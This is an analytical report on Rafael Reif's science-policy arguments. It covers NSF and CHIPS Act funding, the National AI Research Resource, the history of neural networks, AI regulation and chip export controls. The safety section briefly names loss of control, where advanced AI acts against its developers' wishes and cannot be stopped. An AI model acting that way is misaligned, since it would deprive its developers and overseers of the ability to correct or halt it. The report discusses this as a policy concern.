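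Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Private investment in American AI in 2025 alone was 14 times the twelve-year total. Neither figure covers only research, since federal contracts include AI that agencies buy for their own use, and much private money goes into data centres and expanding businesses. Still, no plausible increase in federal grants would let universities compete with companies at training the largest models.

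The federal government gives researchers access to computers, data and AI tools through the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, three months after Reif's statement. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to end in January 2026 but is becoming permanent. According to NSF, it has supported more than 800 research projects. In September 2026 NSF announced a centre to run the resource, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will receive $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026), an amount that American companies and investors put into AI in just over an hour, on average, in 2025.

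That comparison is a little unfair, because the award covers only the running of the resource, not research or buying computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Federal agencies and more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, provide the resources that researchers use. So the programme addresses the shortage Reif described, but leaves academics partly dependent on the companies he wanted them to be independent of.

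### Who invented neural networks?

Reif's 2025 list of American university inventions included the neural networks behind generative AI. In his April 2026 essay, he credited them more broadly to "scientists in the United States".

This is mostly fair for the early history. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943, while working in Chicago. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early learning machine, at a Cornell laboratory. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, working in San Diego and Pittsburgh, popularized backpropagation, which traces errors back through a neural network's connections and is still used to train these networks. Seppo Linnainmaa, in Finland, had published the underlying mathematics in 1970.

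Much of the later work happened in Canada. Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. In 2012 he and two of his students there built AlexNet, an image-recognition system that beat its rivals so easily that much of the field switched to neural networks. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li had begun at Princeton and continued at Stanford. In 2014 a group at the University of Montreal introduced attention, which lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most for each part of its answer. In 2017 a team at Google built the transformer, which is based almost entirely on attention and is used in nearly all of today's large language models.

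Reif's version therefore leaves out both Canada and Google. Canada's part fits his general case for public research quite well, since Canadian public funding helped sustain research on neural networks while they were out of fashion. Google's part fits less well, because he told Congress that leaps of this kind were most likely to come from universities, and the most important one of the past decade came from a company. Google also published the design, so its competitors could use it. At least for a time, some AI companies did the kind of research that Reif thought had largely disappeared with Bell Labs.

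### Safety and regulation

Reif treats AI safety as a matter for both research and regulation. In the 2023 statement, his main concerns were bias, hallucination (when a model makes things up) and the difficulty of explaining how a model reached its answer. He wanted the government to fund work on all three, and said the faults and social effects of AI "cannot be an afterthought". He had already taken this position as MIT president. AAU's *Prepare students for a future of artificial intelligence* quotes an article he wrote then, which urged people to be "alert to the risks posed by AI" but added that this was "no time to be afraid".

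He argued that regulation and innovation are compatible. Most widely used technologies in the United States are subject to regulation, liability law and contract law, and he saw no reason to exempt AI. He suggested first making sure that existing rules covered AI in the fields where they already applied. For new rules, he thought Congress should set the outline and leave the details to agencies.

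Reif responded to people who thought Congress didn't understand AI well enough by pointing to aviation. He said members of Congress were neither aircraft engineers nor pilots when they set up the Federal Aviation Administration in the 1930s. Congress actually created that agency in 1958, but the comparison still works because it created a predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Authority, in 1938.

Reif used cars to argue that rules can encourage research. Regulation led companies and universities to do more work on pollution control and passenger safety, and he expected rules on AI to do the same for bias, hallucination and explanation. The comparison only partly holds. A regulator can limit exhaust fumes, measure them and leave engineers to work out how to meet the limit. Hallucination is somewhat similar, because testers can count false answers, but there is no agreed way to measure whether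 an explanation truly describes how a model reached its answer. A rule requiring explanations might mostly produce ones that sound convincing, in which case the research would have to come before the rule.

Reif also wanted regulations to ensure that people are "always in the loop" when AI is used in civilian or military decisions. He didn't say which decisions he meant. Taken literally, the rule would cover spam filters and the systems that block suspicious card payments, which work only because nobody has to approve each decision. The rule makes more sense for more serious decisions, such as a medical diagnosis or a military strike, but a person who can't tell why a model made a recommendation may approve it anyway. The human control Reif wanted therefore depends on progress in research on explaining how models reach their recommendations.

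In the statement, Reif did not discuss loss of control, the danger that advanced AI might act against its developers' wishes and that people might be unable to stop it. He also did not ask for safety tests before companies release powerful models. The occasion may partly explain this, since Reif noted that the forum was about innovation and said he would not go into detail on regulation, and Schumer held a separate forum on extreme risks that December. Some of the work Reif wanted, especially on how models reach their answers, would also help with loss of control, but he didn't make that connection.

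### Are chip controls futile?

The United States has limited exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In May 2025, Reif called this kind of policy "ultimately futile." As evidence, he wrote that DeepSeek had built a strong model without the huge number of advanced chips people thought it would need. He argued that China would sooner or later invent its way around any obstacle.

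Others reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less. Later in May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025). Huang knows the industry well, but his company wants to sell its chips to China.

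DeepSeek is weaker evidence against export controls than it seemed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that the company reported training a model about as good as GPT-4 for $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments or the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek also said it used Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, testified to Congress that for an earlier chip of this kind, the A800, Nvidia slowed the connections between chips but left their processing power unchanged. The government didn't block either chip until October 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the first version of the controls had a large gap, but it is much weaker evidence of what a stricter version would do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s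 Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) had called the view that the controls are "futile" shortsighted three months before Reif's essay.

In April 2026 Reif wrote that China had not managed to make leading-edge chips for training the most advanced AI models, although it had built the world's largest capacity for older kinds. When NPR asked him how long China would need to catch up, he didn't give a date. He said the United States was very strong at designing AI chips but weaker at making them. The country depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which needed equipment from America, Japan and the Netherlands. He wanted to keep this alliance together. He said China was trying to do everything alone and, when asked whether it could, answered that the Chinese had "done miracles".

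That description also explains why controls can work. To make the best chips, a country needs machines and skills from several places, most of them American allies. China may eventually learn to do without them, as Reif expects, but that could take many years.

Chinese companies had been avoiding the import problem by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The government tried to close this gap too, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences aimed at restricting their access to large amounts of this computing power. The Business Times reported a week later that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The new rule could also push Z.AI's delayed flagship into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat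 as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months.

The Moonshot and Z.AI estimates come from unnamed people, only days after the rule began, and enforcement may be weak. Chinese companies are also still finding ways to manage with less. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size, which is the kind of invention Reif predicted. But if a company expects to take twice as long over each new model, the controls are having an effect. Reif may still be right that they won't stop China in the end, but they could be worth keeping because AI is improving so quickly that even a six-month delay could matter.

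## What did critics of the bill predict, and what has the law delivered?

When the Endless Frontier Act appeared in 2020, some critics expected it to damage basic science. Others thought universities were the wrong place to develop technology, or that the government shouldn't choose technologies at all. Reif answered them that December in *To Compete with China, America Needs the Endless Frontier Act*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, the policy magazine that had published several of the criticisms.

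### Would it hurt basic science?

Arden Bement, a former director of NSF, feared that the bill would lead the members of Congress who set NSF's budget to see the new technologies as more important than curiosity-driven research (Gwynne, 2020, *Bipartisan bill aims to revamp National Science Foundation*). He preferred to give the money to agencies already responsible for supporting particular technologies. France Córdova, who had stepped down as NSF's director in March 2020, thought fundamental and applied research had become much harder to separate.

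*Senate Aiming to Pass Endless Frontier Act and Chip Funding This Spring* (Ambrose, 2021) quotes Reif's reply that the bill "rightly creates a wall between the new and existing directorates". According to AIP, the American Institute of Physics, the bill banned moving money into the new directorate from the rest of NSF but allowed transfers the other way. The ban would stop officials from moving money out of the biology budget and into the directorate midyear, but it didn't address Bement's worry about how much each side would get in the first place. A stronger safeguard in the bill cut off the directorate's funding if funding for the rest of NSF fell behind inflation.

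### Could universities do the job?

Patrick Windham, a former Senate staff member, and the science policy scholars Christopher Hill and David Cheney argued in *Improving the Endless Frontier Act*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the bill relied on the wrong institutions. They wrote that most radical new technologies of recent decades came from companies or from engineering teams funded by agencies such as DARPA and NASA. University discoveries contributed to that work, but universities weren't equipped to run large engineering projects or turn the results into products. They also thought the bill neglected the small, steady improvements that keep existing industries competitive.

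Windham, Hill and Cheney also objected to the list of ten technologies, because they doubted that a fixed list would leave room for unproven approaches, as machine learning once was. By the 1990s, AI based on expert systems had stalled, and researchers such as Daphne Koller of Stanford persuaded DARPA and other agencies to back machine learning instead. Washington had also tried to pick "critical technologies" in the 1990s and failed, partly because every group lobbied for its own favourite. The 2020 list simply named AI, so it wouldn't have excluded Koller's work, but a list that broad does little to narrow the choice of research.

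As an alternative, they suggested more money for DARPA, similar agencies in other departments, and more support for existing manufacturing institutes. They also wanted NSF to run a pilot programme in which university teams would work under contracts with milestones and could hire full-time engineers. The programme would grow only if it succeeded.

Reif thought this was too timid. He wrote that small experiments spread across several agencies were unlikely to prevent "the next 5G debacle", a reference to America's weakness in 5G telecommunications. He added that people had been just as sceptical about new agencies modelled on DARPA. Even if they were, that doesn't show that universities can do this work, and a larger budget wouldn't make them engineering companies.

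Reif gave a better answer in July 2021, when he argued that NSF suited the task because it covered many fields, knew both universities and industry, and paid for research that also trained students. He mainly wanted the directorate to fund use-inspired basic research, which universities can do. He and his critics disagreed less about that narrower goal than it seemed, although the bill also provided for test beds and help in bringing products to market.

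### Industrial policy and public values

The Heritage Foundation's *The Endless Frontier Act Is Deeply Flawed* made the free-market objection that the bill would "actively damage the U.S. economy" instead of helping the country compete. John Alic, by contrast, called science funding by itself "a weak lever in industrial policy" in *Endless Industrial Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Supporters of the bill often cited the internet and semiconductors, but Alic pointed out that the defence and intelligence agencies behind such successes spend almost all their money on private industry.

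Reif wrote that "throwing around" the term industrial policy was "not a serious mode of analysis", whether people meant it as praise or blame. He was right that the label settles nothing, but free-market critics who use it have a practical worry that politicians will steer the money towards their own states and friends. Reif proposed no real safeguard against this until 2026, when he called for an independent corporation.

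In *Blinded by the Frontier*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Nicholas Weller and three colleagues argued that the bill let scientists and officials choose the problems, and that its promised jobs and prosperity might never reach people whom earlier progress had left behind. They wanted NSF to let communities help define the problems, and suggested projects such as cheap filters for towns with lead in their water.

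Reif had already asked for the directorate's work to include the humanities and social sciences. This only partly answered the objection, since a sociologist is an expert rather than a member of the affected community. In 2021 he also argued that competitiveness should come first because it would affect the country's ability to deal with climate change and inequality, an assumption Weller and colleagues had questioned.

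### How Congress rewrote it

By April 2021, the sponsors had dropped the new name for NSF and the separate deputy director for technology, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The Senate Commerce Committee then cut the directorate's five-year budget from $100 billion to about $45 billion. An amendment from Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, removed another $16 billion and recommended $17 billion for the Energy Department.

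Ambrose (2021), in *Senate Taking Endless Frontier Act Dispute Into Floor Debate*, describes the dispute over that amendment. Luján and 19 other senators had argued that the Energy Department's national laboratories already worked on these technologies and were better at protecting secrets. Fifteen of the 20 represented states with such laboratories. Young called the change a "poison pill", accused its supporters of looking after local interests, and complained that nobody had said what the money was for. He later relented and acknowledged that the laboratories did some exceptional work.

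Senators also argued over how to share research money among the states. Their bill reserved at least 20% of NSF's funds for states that had historically received little. The House preferred to help universities outside the top 100 in research, and those serving minority students, wherever they were. Reif supported the aim of helping every region but warned against "leaving some premier vessels high and dry". MIT is one of the leading universities he was referring to, so he had an obvious interest. The final law kept the 20% target but gave NSF until 2029 to reach it.

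The Senate passed the package by 68 votes to 32 in June 2021. All the opponents were Republicans except Bernie Sanders, who called the chip subsidies "corporate welfare" and wanted more conditions on them. In the House, Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the Science Committee, said the Senate risked imposing "a new, ill-fitting mission on NSF". Ambrose noted that many scientific societies backed the House's version and few had endorsed the Senate's.

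The House and Senate differed most over the directorate's budget. For fiscal year 2026, the Senate proposed $9.3 billion, or 43% of NSF's budget, and the House proposed $3.5 billion, or 19%. ITIF (2022), the think tank where Atkinson works, complained that the House was sidelining the directorate. The final law authorized $3.8 billion, close to the House's figure. It still gave the directorate a broad assignment, with a list of ten technologies and a second list of national challenges that includes climate change and unequal access to education.

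### Cash for chips

The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated about $52 billion for semiconductors but only set spending targets for science. The Senate Commerce Committee's *USICA Division B Summary for NSF, DOC, NIST, and NASA* puts NSF's share of those targets at $81 billion over five years, $36 billion above its existing funding path.

Most of the chip money, $39 billion, was for factories, and companies could also claim a tax credit. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed awards worth more than $30 billion. It awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for its plants in Arizona, where the company began making advanced chips in late 2024. Reif joined TSMC's board as an independent director in 2021.

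Intel has had more trouble. The department awarded it up to $7.9 billion, but in early 2025 the company delayed its first Ohio factory until at least 2030. That August the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded but not yet paid out. Taxpayers will share in any recovery, which answers part of Sanders's complaint. But the conflict of interest that Reif objects to is serious here, because the government now owns part of one chipmaker while it subsidizes that company's competitors.

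Funding for chip research has been less secure than funding for the factories. In August 2025, the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that the Biden administration had chosen to run a national semiconductor research centre. Reif had asked for this kind of research in his 2023 statement on AI.

### What NSF received

The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) lists what the law authorized each year. Joel Widder, who has spent much of his career advocating for NSF, gives the fullest account of the directorate's actual budget. The table combines these figures with the amounts Congress appropriated, in billions of dollars.

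| Fiscal year | NSF authorized | NSF appropriated | Directorate authorized | Directorate's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | about 9.9 | 1.5 | about 0.88 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.06 | 3.35 | 0.62 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.06 | 3.55 | no comparable figure |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.75 | 3.8 | 0.90 |
| 2027 | 18.9 | undecided | 4.1 | undecided |

Over the law's first four years, Congress appropriated about $37 billion of the $62 billion it had authorized for NSF. NSF could not spend all of that, because in 2025 President Trump cancelled $234 million for building research facilities.

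Jerry Moran, the senior Republican on NSF's budget in the Senate, warned colleagues in May 2021 that it would be hard to get "anyplace close to the authorized levels". Congress had passed laws in 2002, 2007 and 2010 authorizing large increases for NSF, and each time it appropriated less than it had authorized. After inflation, NSF's 2025 appropriation was only $195 million higher than in 2003. Reif also saw the risk of a shortfall. He and Schwarzman asked for the money soon after Biden signed the law, and Reif was still asking for it in 2025.

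The White House requested $3.9 billion for NSF's 2026 budget, a cut of 57%, but Congress provided $8.75 billion. In April 2026 the White House asked for $4 billion for 2027, AIP reported. By late 2026, Senate appropriators were proposing a modest increase for NSF while the House was not, and Congress faced a funding deadline of 11 December. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) concludes that the appropriations committees "never stopped defending" the agency.

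However, an appropriation doesn't guarantee that researchers can keep the money. Starting in April 2025, NSF terminated more than 1,500 grants, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation. A federal judge later ordered it to restore some of the grants at the University of California.

### Who paid for the new directorate?

Congress gave NSF's main research account the same amount in 2026 as in 2024, about $7.18 billion. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that the technology directorate's budget rose 46%, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%. The social sciences lost 40%, biology 27%, geosciences 22% and engineering 17%.

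Basic science lost ground, as Bement had feared, but Congress wasn't to blame. It had told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, and NSF cut all six by more than that. Reif's wall against transfers didn't prevent the cuts, because Congress funds the research account as a whole and NSF divides it up. The agency could give the older directorates less without transferring anything. The 2020 bill's inflation rule would have helped, since under it the new directorate would have received nothing in 2024 or 2026.

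By Widder's figures, the technology directorate's $283 million gain accounts for only a third of the older directorates' losses. Most of the other money they lost went to polar research, administration and programmes that cut across NSF. The technology directorate had also taken the biggest cut in 2024, when its budget fell by about 30%. Widder's subtitle, which describes what it "has cost" the older directorates, should therefore be read with some care.

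NSF hasn't explained the cuts. In June 2026, Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that the agency was trimming hundreds of basic science programmes by 20% to 30% or more, though its overall budget was down just 3%. Unnamed sources suspected that the money was for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative in the technology directorate. The Earth and space science magazine Eos noted that NSF's 2026 budget contained no money for X-Labs. NSF said in May that it might fund about six X-Labs at up to $300 million each over six years. That comes to at most $300 million a year, about as much as the directorate gained. Unless NSF is setting aside several years of funding at once, X-Labs can't account for the whole loss.

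In September 2026, Brian Stone, who was running NSF, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that the agency's "core mission has not changed" and that it was "redoubling" its commitment to foundational research. The 2026 budget is hard to reconcile with those statements.

X-Labs also looks rather like the pilot that Windham, Hill and Cheney suggested, with contracts and milestones in place of ordinary grants. But they wanted to start small and find out whether universities could do the work, while NSF's first version of the idea was for teams "operating outside of existing academic, start-up, and industry constraints" (APS News, 2026). The White House wants to go further. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration planned to move research money away from universities and towards individual researchers and companies, according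 to MeriTalk. The directorate Reif championed has survived, but the government is using it for something quite different from his plan.

Nobody has tested that plan. The directorate opened with programmes from elsewhere in NSF that had been worth $369 million in 2021, and by 2026 it had less than a twentieth of the $20 billion a year first proposed. By law, 41% of its 2025 budget went to small businesses. We therefore can't tell from the last few years whether universities could create new industries with enough money, as Reif believed and Windham, Hill and Cheney denied.

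The closest thing to a test is the Regional Innovation Engines, a programme of regional partnerships. According to NSF's *Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships*, an initial $150 million for ten of these partnerships attracted more than $1 billion in matching commitments from companies, charities and local governments. NSF added 12 more partnerships in July 2026. The matching commitments are a good sign that local partners are interested, but they don't show that the programme has led to products or jobs.

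Weller and colleagues worried that the public would have too little influence over what NSF studied. Since then, the agency has also weakened the field that studies how technology affects people. NSF's leaders have told staff that they will dissolve the social sciences directorate, which would leave seven directorates, as many as the agency had before it created the one for technology.
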